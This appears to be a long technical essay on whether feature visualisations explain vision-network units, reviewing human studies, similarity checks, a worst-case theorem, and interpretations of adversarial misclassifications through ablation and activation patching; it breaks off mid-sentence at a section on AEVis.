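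ResNet-50's 83% is 23 points above its baseline and the transformer's 80% is about 26 points above its own, so the transformer has the larger gain despite its lower score. Ruling out answers may also be easier with photographs than with synthetic images, which may have increased the photographs' lead. This cannot explain all of that lead, because participants also did better with photographs when Borowski and colleagues showed them a single strongly activating reference image.

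### Tests of MACO and VITAL

MACO, which fixes the strength of each wave in an image, and VITAL, which matches the activations of real photographs, both produce more natural-looking pictures. Fel and colleagues tested MACO with a version of the covered-square task. They recruited 191 people and excluded 17 who did significantly worse than chance, leaving 174. Each person saw MACO's pictures with the transparency mask, MACO's pictures without it, the older method's pictures, or no pictures. The trials covered 19 classes in each of VGG-16, ResNet50 and a ViT.

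The odds of a correct answer were 2.0 times as high with MACO's masked pictures as with no pictures, and 2.5 times as high with its unmasked pictures. Someone who would be right 60% of the time without pictures would be right 75% of the time with the masked ones and 79% with the unmasked ones. The older method was not significantly better than no pictures. The ViT was the hardest network to predict.

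All the units in this study were class outputs, such as "broccoli" or "peacock". A participant who recognised broccoli in the visualisation could choose the copy in which the broccoli was still visible. The word "broccoli" might have worked just as well, but the study had no condition that used words or dataset examples instead. Predicting units in the middle of a network is probably harder, because they often respond to things that have no name.

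In a pilot study, Fel and colleagues followed the 2021 procedure, and people who saw no visualisations still got 83% right because one of the squares often covered only background. For the main study, they moved that square onto another object or a different part of the same object. The 2021 participants had scored only 60% without references, so percentages from different versions of the task are not comparable.

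Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to rate how well pictures from VITAL and other methods matched a given word and a set of reference photographs, and to name what the pictures showed. These tasks measure whether people can recognise what a picture shows, not whether they can predict a unit's activation, and the ratings have no chance level to compare against. Participants judged the pictures against the photographs, so the photographs were not tested as an alternative explanation. Neither study shows whether the newer pictures are more useful than dataset examples.

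### A program in place of the participants

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing people on every unit of InceptionV1 would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people.

Let E⁺ be the strongly activating references, E⁻ the weakly activating ones, and q⁺ and q⁻ the two test photographs. The program calculates s(q, E), the average similarity between a test photograph and a set of references. It then works out how much closer each test photograph is to E⁺ than to E⁻:

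$$\Delta_+=s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-),\qquad \Delta_-=s(q^-,E^+)-s(q^-,E^-)$$

The logistic function σ turns the difference between these two values into a probability of choosing correctly:

$$p=\sigma\big(\alpha(\Delta_+-\Delta_-)\big)$$

The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) of a unit is the average of p over 20 such trials. Suppose q⁺ has similarities of 0.60 to E⁺ and 0.30 to E⁻, while q⁻ has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45. Then Δ₊ is 0.30, Δ₋ is −0.10, and their difference is 0.40. The paper gives α as 0.16, but multiplying the difference by 0.16 would make p 0.52 here, and p could never exceed 0.66. Since many units score close to 1, the program presumably divides by 0.16 instead, which makes p 0.92.

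The score's correlation with people's accuracy was 0.80 across units and 0.98 across networks. Random variation in the human answers limits the correlation across units to about 0.82, so 0.80 is close to the maximum. Zimmermann and colleagues also used the MIS to choose new units before testing them on people. They took the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring untested units from each of two networks, InceptionV1 and ResNet-50. The accuracy of 236 new participants was close to the predicted values of 0.99 for the highest-scoring units and about 0.6 for the lowest-scoring ones. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) also compares human judgements with automated measures, including how clear the common theme of a set of examples is and whether the set has several themes.

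Zimmermann and colleagues then applied the MIS to more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. InceptionV1 scored highest, and more accurate classifiers tended to score lower. An exploratory comparison found no systematic difference between a network's original units and sparse autoencoder features, whereas in Zhou and colleagues' pilot on DINOv3, an AI model rated the features much clearer than the neurons. The two comparisons used different networks and different kinds of picture, and neither is large enough to be conclusive. Most of the MIS results use dataset examples. For synthetic images, Zimmermann and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 with human scores, but only across networks.

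The MIS predicts human accuracy on the two-photograph task almost as well as the noise in the data allows, even though DreamSim has no information about the unit except the images on the screen. People can evidently do well by comparing how images look, without working out which part of an image causes the response. Even a network with random weights scores above chance, apparently because many of its units respond to colour. A high score therefore shows that the images at each end of a unit's range resemble one another, but not that the unit is important to the network's decisions.

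All these experiments used clean images, most of them from the extremes of a unit's activation range, so a good score does not show that people can predict how a unit will respond to an adversarial image.

### Combining visualisations with other evidence

Fel and colleagues argue that visualisations have done badly in these tests partly because people had to use them in isolation, and recommend using them to supplement other methods. The 2021 experiment included a relevant mixed condition, in which participants saw five photographs and four synthetic images for each unit. They did no better than participants who saw only one kind of image.

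This counts against the idea that showing both kinds of image is enough. But the synthetic images replaced four of the nine photographs instead of being added to them, and participants typically answered within seconds. Cammarata and colleagues followed up the curve detectors' visualisations with further experiments, but none of the prediction studies let participants do anything similar. The studies also did not measure what *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls debugging utility, meaning how much an explanation improves people's chances of fixing a network's error.

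In their main study, Colin and colleagues gave people more information about each feature. They trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers and explained each feature with a MACO picture, nine dataset examples and heat maps showing where the feature fired in those examples. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. In one task, participants clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to fire. In the other, they described the feature in words and rated their confidence.

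Colin and colleagues scored each click by its rank on the new photograph's heat map, scaled so that the map's average value counted as 50 and its maximum as 100. If the average value ranks above 60% of the pixels, for example, a click on a pixel that ranks above 90% of them scores 50 + 50 × (90 − 60)/(100 − 60) = 87.5. The median scores were:

| Model | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 |
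| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 79.7 |
| DINOv3 | Images without labels | 79.6 |
| SigLIP | Images with captions | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 | Images without labels | 71.0 |

People scored well above the chance level of 50 at locating the features of each of the six models. The general-purpose models scored lower than ViT-B, which is the fair model to compare them with because it is the same size. Models whose features fired in small, distinct areas scored higher (correlation 0.91), though six models are few for calculating a correlation. The heat maps only estimate where a feature fires. Scoring the same clicks with a different attribution method lowered every result by 6 to 14 points, but ViT-B still scored highest.

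Every participant saw all three kinds of evidence, so the study does not show how much the MACO picture contributed. Participants were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, but different participants' descriptions of the same feature agreed less for DINOv2 than for any other model.

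## Whether visualisations and photographs activate the same units

A visualisation made for a "cat" unit might look like a cat and strongly activate the unit, but through earlier units that photographs of cats barely activate. It would then tell us little about how the network recognises a cat in a photograph. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested for this by comparing activations layer by layer. They also proved a theorem about how little a unit's strongest and weakest responses reveal about the rest of its behaviour.

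### Comparing activations layer by layer

The test used class units of InceptionV1, because it is clear what a "cat" unit should respond to. For each of ten randomly chosen classes, Geirhos and colleagues made ten visualisations with the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. They ran the visualisations and ImageNet photographs through the network, leaving out any photograph that it misclassified.

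To compare two images, they used Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each activation in a layer with its rank and measures how well the two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose a layer has only five activations:

| Image | Activations | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Cat photograph A | 9, 4, 7, 1, 2 | 5, 3, 4, 1, 2 |
| Cat photograph B | 8, 3, 5, 2, 1 | 5, 3, 4, 2, 1 |
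| Cat visualisation | 3, 20, 6, 8, 1 | 2, 5, 3, 4, 1 |

The correlation is 0.9 between the two photographs and −0.2 between photograph A and the visualisation. The visualisation's activation of 20 counts only as the highest of the five, so a single extreme value cannot dominate the result.

Even unrelated photographs have something in common, such as a blue sky, so the raw correlation is hard to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues therefore put it on a scale:

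$$\text{similarity}=\frac{V-D}{S-D}$$

S is the average correlation between photographs of the same class, D is the average between photographs of different classes, and V is the average between visualisations and photographs of their class. The score is 1 if a cat visualisation resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them no more than an aeroplane photograph does. If S is 0.5, D is 0.3 and V is 0.34, the score is 0.2.

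Comparing every pair of photographs in all 1,000 classes would have taken about 1,800 years, so the researchers compared only a sample of the pairs from their ten classes.

The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and then rose. Two other similarity measures, which use the activations instead of their ranks, gave the same result. Low scores in the earliest layers matter little, since a picture can have unusual edges and colours and still show the right object. But the low scores continued into layers that, according to Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, respond to parts of objects.

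The late rise in similarity does not by itself show that the network processes visualisations and photographs in the same way. The last layers feed the class unit almost directly, so any image that activates that unit strongly has to activate many of the units with positive weights just below it. Geirhos and colleagues themselves caution that similar activations near the output may have arisen in different ways.

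### What a score can establish

They conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. This goes beyond the evidence, which covers only the class units of one network and one visualisation method. *Probing the Probes* (2025), a study of how networks represent concepts, cites the result as a finding about convolutional networks in general. Units in the middle of a network have fewer layers beneath them than class units do. For the curve detectors, there is separate evidence from photographs, drawings and weights that the visualisations match the units' behaviour.

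A reviewer asked whether the visualisations scored badly only because they are unlike the training images, so Geirhos and colleagues recalculated S and D with two other sets of photographs. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs of the ImageNet classes, on which standard networks are 10 to 15% less accurate. NINCO contains only photographs of objects that belong to none of those classes. Photographs of the same class in these sets still resembled each other much more than visualisations resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers.

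This rules out the idea that any unfamiliar image would score as low. But it compares unfamiliar photographs with one another, whereas the original test compares two kinds of image, visualisations and photographs. A closer control would compare drawings or paintings of cats with photographs of cats. If the drawings or paintings also scored near 0, the low score would be much weaker evidence against visualisations in particular.

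The layout of the picture may also lower the score. The comparison treats each position in an activation map as a separate value, which gives 802,816 values in the largest layer. A visualisation covered in cat faces would therefore differ from a photograph of one cat even if both activated the same channels. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing the images would show how much layout affects the score.

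Geirhos and colleagues call the check necessary but not sufficient. Suppose every training photograph of a cow shows it on grass, and the "cow" unit responds only to the grass. A realistic visualisation of a cow on grass would pass the check, although the unit does not respond to the cow. Dataset examples pass automatically because they are photographs, even when nobody can tell which part of them the unit responds to.

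The same example suggests that a correct visualisation may not always pass. A visualisation that correctly showed only grass would lack the cow that all the photographs contain, so it might score lower than the misleading one. A low score is a good reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove that the visualisation shows the wrong pattern.

### Two units with the same extremes

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can change its visualisations while barely changing its behaviour on photographs. Their theorem concerns untampered networks and starts from the fact that knowing where a function is largest and smallest does not determine its values in between.

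Take an image of two pixels, with brightnesses a and b between 0 and 1, and two units that compute

$$f_1=0.9a+0.1b,\qquad f_2=0.1a+0.9b$$

Both units give their lowest response, 0, when both pixels are black, and their highest, 1, when both are white. Their visualisations are therefore identical. But for the image (1, 0), the first unit gives 0.9 and the second 0.1. Someone who knows only the extremes has to make the same prediction for both units, so they will be wrong by at least 0.4 about one of them. They cannot tell whether either unit's response is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

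The same can happen with larger patterns. If a is the amount of dog in an image and b the amount of tennis ball, the search produces a picture of a dog with a ball for both units. The ball need not appear if it has no effect on the unit, but a weight of 0.1 is enough for the search to include the whole ball.

### The theorem and its function classes

The theorem makes the task easier than it is in practice. It assumes that the search has found the exact images that give the highest and lowest responses, and that the viewer knows both values, f_max and f_min. The viewer must then predict the unit's response to any other image.

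A guess halfway between the two values is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that no rule for making predictions can guarantee anything better. For any rule and any unit f, there is another function f′ with the same extremes for which the rule's prediction D satisfies

$$\max_x\lvert f'(x)-D(x)\rvert\ \ge\ \frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

The proof uses two functions of one input, x, that both have their minimum, 0, at x = 0 and their maximum, 1, at x = 1. The first stays at 0 until x = ½ and then rises in a straight line to 1. The second rises to 1 by x = ½ and stays there. At x = ½, the first equals 0 and the second equals 1, so any single prediction of the value there is wrong by at least ½ for one of them.

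Knowing more about the function could rule out one of the two, so Geirhos and colleagues considered increasingly restrictive classes of function. They got the same answers for predicting the exact value as for predicting it within a chosen error.

| What the viewer knows about the function | Can they predict its value? | Can they tell whether it is nearer the maximum or minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
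| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network that fits some training data as well as possible | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit L | No | Only for small L |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It only ever rises, or only ever falls, as its inputs increase | No | No |
| It is convex, so it never goes above a straight line joining two of its points | No | No |
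| It is a weighted sum of several inputs, plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum with one input, plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The two functions in the proof are piecewise linear and never decrease, and a large enough neural network can compute both exactly. This settles several rows. Convexity rules out the function that climbs early, which reduces the guaranteed error from half the range to a quarter.

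The limit on the slope, L, matters more for image networks. With L = 1, only a straight line can climb from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, so the viewer knows the whole function. With L = 2, both functions in the proof are possible again. If an attack changes each pixel by at most 0.007 and moves an activation by half its range, L is at least 0.5/0.007, or about 71. Ordinary networks are therefore probably far from the favourable case of L = 1. Geirhos and colleagues note that a smaller L is associated with greater resistance to adversarial images, which is a theoretical reason to expect more reliable visualisations from robust networks.

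For weighted sums, the result depends on how the search limits the image. The two-pixel units share a visualisation because each pixel has its own maximum brightness. If the search instead fixes the length of the whole image at 1, as Erhan and colleagues did, the images that activate the units most are about (0.99, 0.11) and (0.11, 0.99), which show the relative sizes of the weights. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a different constraint can make such functions predictable. They also make a small mistake in their proof, where they state that a minimum at (0, 0) always determines a weighted sum of two inputs. The functions f₁ and f₂ are a counterexample. Correcting the mistake makes the theorem slightly stronger.

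### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem guarantees that a misleading function exists, but not that any trained network contains one. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. They leave open how often training produces such functions, because finding out would require a much better theory of what networks learn.

The row about training data is weaker than it sounds, because it allows any data. The proof uses images drawn uniformly from the whole input space, almost all of which look like static. A researcher studying InceptionV1 knows that it learned from ImageNet photographs. This must rule out many functions, but no row of the table includes it.

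The theorem also concerns a prediction rule's worst error over all possible images, so a rule could be accurate on nearly every photograph and still fail. This standard is reasonable for studying attacks, but it is harsh if the goal is only to understand how a unit responds to photographs.

People who saw synthetic images predicted the responses of randomly chosen units better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction, because a viewer's way of interpreting the images may work for some functions and fail for others, and the viewer can't know which. But these successes would be hard to explain if misleading functions were as common as helpful ones. Most of the successes, however, came from photographs that produced extreme responses, and the theorem gives reason to doubt predictions of the values in between, where people did much worse.

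Users can also look at dataset examples, but Geirhos and colleagues point out that two simple functions can agree on their five or ten strongest images and still differ near them. Selecting examples by an activation cutoff adds another bias. Zhou and colleagues show that when strong activations are rare, the selected images tend to lie just above the cutoff, so they can misrepresent the unit's strongest responses. The effect was small in their two-dimensional test. At the highest setting, 1.9% of the samples above the cutoff lay within 0.05 of it, compared with 0.8% using their reweighting method.

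These objections are weaker when a researcher samples the whole range of a unit's activations, as Cammarata and colleagues did for a curve detector. The researcher then knows how the unit responds to hundreds of photographs of different kinds, and can also inspect the weights that produce those responses. The unit could still respond unexpectedly to an image unlike any of those photographs, and an attacker can search for such an image.

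In a one-page summary of their work, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them. This advice seems right even if the theorem's worst case is rare, because the two-pixel units show that an accurate visualisation can support two incompatible descriptions.

### More linear networks

Geirhos and colleagues think researchers could either abandon activation maximisation or build networks whose structure makes the pictures more reliable, for instance by making the units more linear. They tested whether more linear units are already easier to understand, using 84 units of InceptionV1 for which Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had measured how well people could predict their responses.

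For each unit, they started from 20 strongly activating photographs and optimised each one for 512 steps. A linear unit's gradient never changes direction, so they measured the angle between the gradients at successive steps. Units with smaller angles at the start of optimisation were easier for people to predict, with a correlation of −0.36. The correlation weakened when they included later steps. A second measure, the distance between the optimisation path and a straight line from its first image to its last, had a correlation of only 0.02 with people's scores.

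Geirhos and colleagues call this evidence very preliminary. Even the better result explains little of the variation between units, and it depends on looking only at the first steps. Greater linearity would not be enough by itself, because the answer in the table for a weighted sum of several inputs is still "no" unless the search uses a suitable constraint. Greater linearity would not necessarily make a network harder to attack, since the edge filter is easy to attack although it is completely linear before negative values become zero.

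### Visualisations that start from a photograph

Geirhos and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new visualisation method should run their check on it. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) did so for a method that starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise and exaggerates whatever activates the chosen unit. The search looks for

$$x^{*}=\arg\max_x\Big(a(x)-\lambda\,\lVert h(x)-h(x_0)\rVert\Big)$$

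where a(x) is the unit's activation, h(x) is the list of activations in an early layer, and λ sets how closely the image must stay to the photograph in that layer. The method also crops both images in the same random way at each step and adds noise.

Measuring the distance in an early layer instead of in pixels visibly changes the result. An image with fine stripes in two similar shades of grey is closer, pixel by pixel, to a plain image in either shade than the two plain images are to each other. But stripe detectors in an early layer respond only to the striped image, so in that layer the plain images are closer to each other than to the striped one. A limit on pixel distance therefore lets the search spread faint patterns over the whole photograph, much as an adversarial attack does, while a limit in the early layer discourages such patterns and concentrates the changes on the relevant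 objects.

The check used 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 classes, each accentuated towards its own class in InceptionV1. It measured similarity with Pearson correlation, excluding the correlation between each accentuated image and its source photograph. Conventional visualisations again scored poorly. With a moderate λ, the accentuated images resembled photographs of their class more than those photographs resembled one another. With λ = 0, they became more like conventional visualisations, while a very large λ gave high scores in early layers and lower scores in later layers.

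Much of this success comes from starting with a photograph, which would score about 1 if left unaltered. But the search can make a class more prominent without losing that similarity. A score above 1 probably means that the search strengthens the features that photographs of the class share, relative to the details peculiar to each one.

Accentuation can help explain a network's mistake. When a network labelled a barber's shop as a truck, accentuation suggested that it had responded to a wrinkled curtain as if it were the side of the truck. But an accentuated image can also mislead. When the target was a class that the original photograph strongly inhibited, accentuation could add features that the network had not detected there. For example, it drew bus-like features on an iguana when the target was "school bus". *Feature Accentuation* therefore recommends using attribution to hide changes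 in areas that did not contribute to the original response. The practical gain was also small in the paper's test with people, who were right 58% of the time with accentuated images and 56% with a dataset example, where guessing would give 50%.

VITAL matches the activations of photographs, which is close to what the check measures. But it ignores position, so its pictures need not score highly on a comparison that includes position. Görgün and colleagues examined the layer just before the output for five breeds of dog. On a two-dimensional map of that layer's activations, VITAL's pictures lay in the middle of the photographs of their breed, while those made with the older Fourier method all fell near one point, far from any photograph. This is encouraging, but the map covers only that layer, so it cannot show whether the pictures also resemble photographs in the earlier layers, where the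 conventional visualisations did worst.

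## Tracing two misclassifications to units: a zero read as a nine, a panda read as a kelpie

Comparing activations layer by layer can also show where in a network an attack takes effect. *Explainable Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks Using Activation Profiles* (Cantareira, Mello and Paulovich, 2021) compares a clean image with its adversarial copy in this way, then visualises the units whose responses changed most. In one case, a small network misclassified a handwritten zero as a nine, and in the other, a much larger network misclassified a giant panda as a kelpie, an Australian sheepdog.

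### From two images to a few units

The procedure has six steps:

1. Attack the image. Run the clean image, the adversarial copy and a background set of ordinary images through the network, and record what each chosen layer puts out.
2. Reduce each image's output in each layer to one number, so that images with similar outputs get similar numbers. The resulting list, one number per layer, is the image's activation profile.
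3. Draw each profile as a line running from layer to layer, and find the layer where the lines of the clean and the attacked image part.
4. In that layer, compare each unit's activation for the two images and rank the units by the size of the difference.
5. Visualise the highest-ranked units by activation maximisation from random noise.
6. Look for their patterns in both images, at the positions where the activation maps differ.

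Step 2 uses UMAP, a standard method for drawing data with many dimensions. For each pair of images i and j, UMAP calculates how strongly i counts j as a neighbour and how strongly j counts i. The two values can differ, because UMAP judges distance relative to how crowded each image's surroundings are. It combines them as

$$p_{ij}=p_{j|i}+p_{i|j}-p_{j|i}\,p_{i|j}$$

so values of 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.9. It then arranges the images along a line so that close neighbours stay close. Cantareira and colleagues add a constraint that keeps each group of images in roughly the same place from one layer to the next. Only distances on the line have a meaning. Whether the nines lie above or below the zeros is an accident of the calculation.

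UMAP can fail badly on adversarial images when it is fitted only to clean ones. Steinberg and Munro (2021), in *Visualizing Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Inputs*, attacked small photographs from ten classes and used UMAP to reduce the activations just before the output to two numbers. They then checked whether each adversarial image landed nearest to a clean image of the class the network had wrongly given it. For an attack closely related to PGD, this happened 99.5% of the time when UMAP processed clean and adversarial images together, but only 14% of the time when they fitted UMAP to the clean images and then applied it to the adversarial ones. Cantareira and colleagues use the safer method of projecting both sets together, but they also recommend the other procedure for comparing further examples against the same background.

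The lines may also separate more suddenly than the network's outputs do, because UMAP concentrates on near neighbours. Suppose an attacked zero moves 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way towards the nines in four successive layers. Its nearest neighbours are zeros in the first two layers and nines in the last two, so its line could jump between the second and third layers even though it moved equally far each time. Distances between the complete outputs would show whether the change was sudden. Cantareira and colleagues avoid these distances because layers differ in size and in the strength of their activations. Dividing each distance by the typical distance between two classes in that layer would largely solve this problem, much as Geirhos and colleagues scaled their correlations.

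### The zero

The digit network has four convolutional layers with 4, 8, 16 and 32 units. Each layer uses three-by-three filters and ReLU, then halves the size of its maps by max-pooling. A last step keeps the strongest activation of each of the 32 units and passes these values to ten outputs, one per digit. The network classified 99% of digits correctly, both in training and on new images.

Cantareira and colleagues attacked 2,000 randomly chosen training images with PGD, using ε = 0.3, a step size of 0.075 and 100 steps. Accuracy on the altered copies was 1.6%. The 2,000 clean images also served as the background, and their profiles show that the network separates some digits earlier than others. Many images of the digit one already form a group in the second layer, whereas fours and nines separate properly only in the fourth.

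The network labelled the attacked copy of a zero as "9". The profiles of the clean and attacked images stayed fairly close through the second layer but diverged before the third, and by the fourth the attacked copy was among the nines. Only one of the eight units in the second layer had a clearly different maximum activation for the two images, but many of the 16 in the third layer did. If the pooling regions are two pixels square, each activation in the third layer depends on an 18-pixel-wide square of the 28-pixel-wide image, so a unit there can respond to a large part of a digit.

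In the activation maps, units that fired more for the clean zero did so mostly at the lower left, and units that fired more for the attacked copy did so mostly right of centre. The attack weakened the lower-left response of units 0 and 13, whose visualisations contain curves, and strengthened the response to branching vertical strokes on the right. These changes fit the misclassification, since a nine often has a vertical stroke on the right and usually lacks the curve that closes a zero at the lower left.

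For each of the 16 units, Cantareira and colleagues then compared the difference in activation between the clean and attacked images with the difference between the unit's average activations for zeros and for nines. Units 0, 11, 13 and 14 changed in line with the class averages. These are not the units that respond most strongly to either digit, so their patterns are secondary. Units 5, 6 and 7 also changed greatly, but not in line with the averages, and the researchers think these units had no effect on the label.

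I find the account of the curves and strokes plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. If the attack had moved the 16 units in random directions, about half would still have moved in the direction that the class averages predict. The interpretation is also flexible, because if a curve at the top had grown stronger instead, it would have been easy to connect that with the loop of the nine. The claim about units 5, 6 and 7 rests only on averages over clean images. An attack can produce combinations of activations that no clean image produces, and the fourth layer might turn those into evidence for a nine.

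The attack had produced nearly 2,000 misclassified copies, so the researchers could easily have checked whether the same four units changed in every zero that became a nine. They could just as easily have added random noise to the zero, of the same size as the attack's perturbation. If a unit changes just as much under random noise while the label stays the same, it is probably only sensitive to noise.

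### The panda

MobileNetV2 is a classifier designed for phones. The version in this experiment has 157 layers and about 3.5 million weights. It labelled an ImageNet photograph of a giant panda correctly with 93% confidence. PGD then altered a copy of the photograph over 200 steps, with the same ε and step size as before, and the classifier labelled this copy "kelpie" with 99% confidence.

Lines through 157 layers would be unreadable, so Cantareira and colleagues began with 11 layers spread across the network. Ten are points where the network adds a block's output to its input, and the eleventh is the last layer before the class scores. For the background they used 2,000 photographs of king penguins, eagles, golden retrievers, giant pandas and kelpies, because a random sample from all 1,000 classes would have been mostly irrelevant. With this background, the profiles can show the attacked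 panda joining the kelpies, but not whether it passed close to a class outside these five.

The profiles stayed close through the first half of the network and diverged between the ends of blocks 14 and 15. A second plot, covering every layer of block 15, located the change at `block_15_project`, a convolutional layer that condenses the block's output into 160 units. The network does not set negative values to zero after this layer, so the researchers summed the absolute values across each unit's map instead of taking the maximum. The units with the highest totals were the same for both images, and the changes were among units with mid-range totals.

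The researchers took the 20 units that differed most between the two images, many of them at the centre of the picture, and chose four that combined a large change with a large output, reasoning that large outputs are the most likely to affect the classification. Units 34 and 143 responded more strongly to the clean panda, and units 89 and 152 to the attacked one.

The case does not explain the misclassification, because the sixth step is missing. Cantareira and colleagues show the visualisations of the four units but do not name the patterns or look for them in the two photographs, and only suggest that an analyst could do so. The reader learns where the network's processing of the two images diverged, but not what in the image led to the kelpie classification.

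Activation maximisation also shows only the patterns that raise a unit's activation. Where this layer passes negative values on to the next, a pattern that pushes a unit far below zero may matter as much. A second visualisation that minimises the activation would show such patterns.

### How large a change of 0.3 is

The value of ε affects how surprising these results are, but Cantareira and colleagues do not state the pixel scale, or whether ε limits the change to each pixel or the length of the whole change. For the digits, a limit on the whole length is unlikely. It would allow an average change of only 0.3/28, or about 0.011, per pixel, less than a fifth of the 0.06 that Szegedy and colleagues needed to reduce digit networks to zero accuracy. If ε limits each pixel, its meaning depends on the scale:

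| Pixel scale | 0.3 in grey levels out of 255 |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 76.5 |
| −1 to 1 | 38 |
| 0 to 255 | 0.3 |

The last row can't apply to any attack saved as an ordinary image file, because rounding pixel values to whole levels would remove the change. The digits probably use the first scale, on which 0.3 is a common limit for attacks on handwritten digits. The Keras version of MobileNetV2, which the researchers used for the panda, normally takes pixel values from −1 to 1.

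Either way, the change is large for a photograph. Steinberg and Munro allowed changes of up to three grey levels, and their iterative attack still cut the network's accuracy to 0.5% on images it had previously classified correctly. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) used limits of two to eight levels. A shift of 38 levels would usually be visible as noise, though a person would still recognise the panda.

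For the zero, a large ε makes the explanation more believable but less remarkable, because the attack could dim the white curve at the lower left to 70% of its brightness and draw a dark grey stroke on the black background at the right. The units may have responded correctly to patterns visible to anyone in the altered picture. A much smaller ε would be a harder test of whether visualisations can explain an attack.

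### Switching units off and swapping their activations

Cantareira and colleagues acknowledge that the units with the largest changes are not necessarily responsible for the classification. To find out, they would have had to interfere with the units, which they did not do.

The simplest intervention is ablation, which forces a unit's output to zero and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied it to a VGG-16 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one harmed recognition of ski resorts in training images. They then removed groups of units and tested the network on other images. The four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

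| Units removed | Ski resort or not (chance 50%) | All 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

This is much stronger evidence than a large activation, because it shows that the network needs these units to recognise ski resorts and can almost do without the others. The right-hand column also shows why the test has to measure the classes in question. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) makes the same point about single units, reporting that removing one hardly affected overall accuracy but significantly reduced accuracy on a few classes. Bau and colleagues go on to interpret adversarial attacks as attacks on the units important to a class. This is compatible with the digit case, since an important unit need not be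 among the most active.

Ablation suits a unit that the attack has excited, such as one that responds to vertical strokes. It is less useful for units 0 and 13, which the attack weakened, because setting them to zero would only continue the attack's work. For these, the better test is activation patching, which runs the attacked image through the network but replaces the chosen units' activations with those from the clean image. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends measuring a difference between two scores and dividing by the gap between the clean and the altered run. Let m be the score for "0" minus the score for "9". The share of the damage that the swap repairs is then

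$$R=\frac{m_{\text{swapped}}-m_{\text{attacked}}}{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{attacked}}}$$

If m is 8 for the clean zero, −4 for the attacked copy and 2 after the swap, R is 6/12, or 0.5.

The digit network is small enough to test every group of four units in the third layer, since there are only 1,820 ways to choose four of the 16. Everything after that layer depends only on its 16 maps, so swapping all of them must give R = 1. The researchers' account would have strong support if swapping units 0, 11, 13 and 14 repaired more than swapping nearly all other groups of four, and swapping units 5, 6 and 7 repaired almost nothing. The researchers could also put the attacked activations of those four units into the clean run to see whether they are enough to turn a zero into a nine.

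*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) swapped activations in both directions between images in a vision transformer trained to count objects. One image contained objects A and B, and the other only A. Moving the middle-layer activation at A's position from the first image into the second changed the count from 1 to 2, although A was present in both. The activation evidently carried information about the whole scene, which would be hard to guess from the object at that position. A unit whose visualisation shows a curve could likewise have a role that the visualisation doesn't suggest.

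The panda needs a little more care because the network adds the output of block 15 to that of block 14, so swapping all 160 units would still leave the attacked signal from block 14 in place. Zero is also not a neutral value in this layer, because activations can be negative, so a unit's average over ordinary photographs would be a better replacement. There are about 26 million groups of four units, too many to try, but a few thousand random groups would be enough for a comparison. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes attribution patching, a faster approximation for cases where a separate run for every component would take too long.

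*From Approximation to Emergence* points out that a successful swap does not prove that the unit is the only cause, because several parts of a network may do the same job. The unit may still matter if the swap fails, since its clean activation may not fit with the attacked activations around it, or the information may be spread over several units. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats swapping one neuron as a special case of swapping a direction in a layer's activations. If a curve feature lies along a direction that combines several units, the swap should follow that direction.

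These tests show whether a unit affects the classification, but not whether its visualisation correctly shows the pattern it responds to. Checking that would require changing the pattern in an image. For example, if units 0 and 13 respond to the lower-left curve of the clean zero, erasing that curve should lower their activations, as the attack did.

### AEVis: which units are enough for the prediction

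AEVis, a tool developed mainly at Tsinghua University, selects units by how much they contribute to the prediction rather than by how much they change. *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) explains this choice with a photograph of a sheepdog and a ball. The most active unit in the network, a 101-layer ResNet, responded to balls, which do not help identify a sheepdog.

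They look instead for the smallest set of units that preserves the prediction, which they call a datapath. A longer version of the work, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020), also titled *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, writes this as

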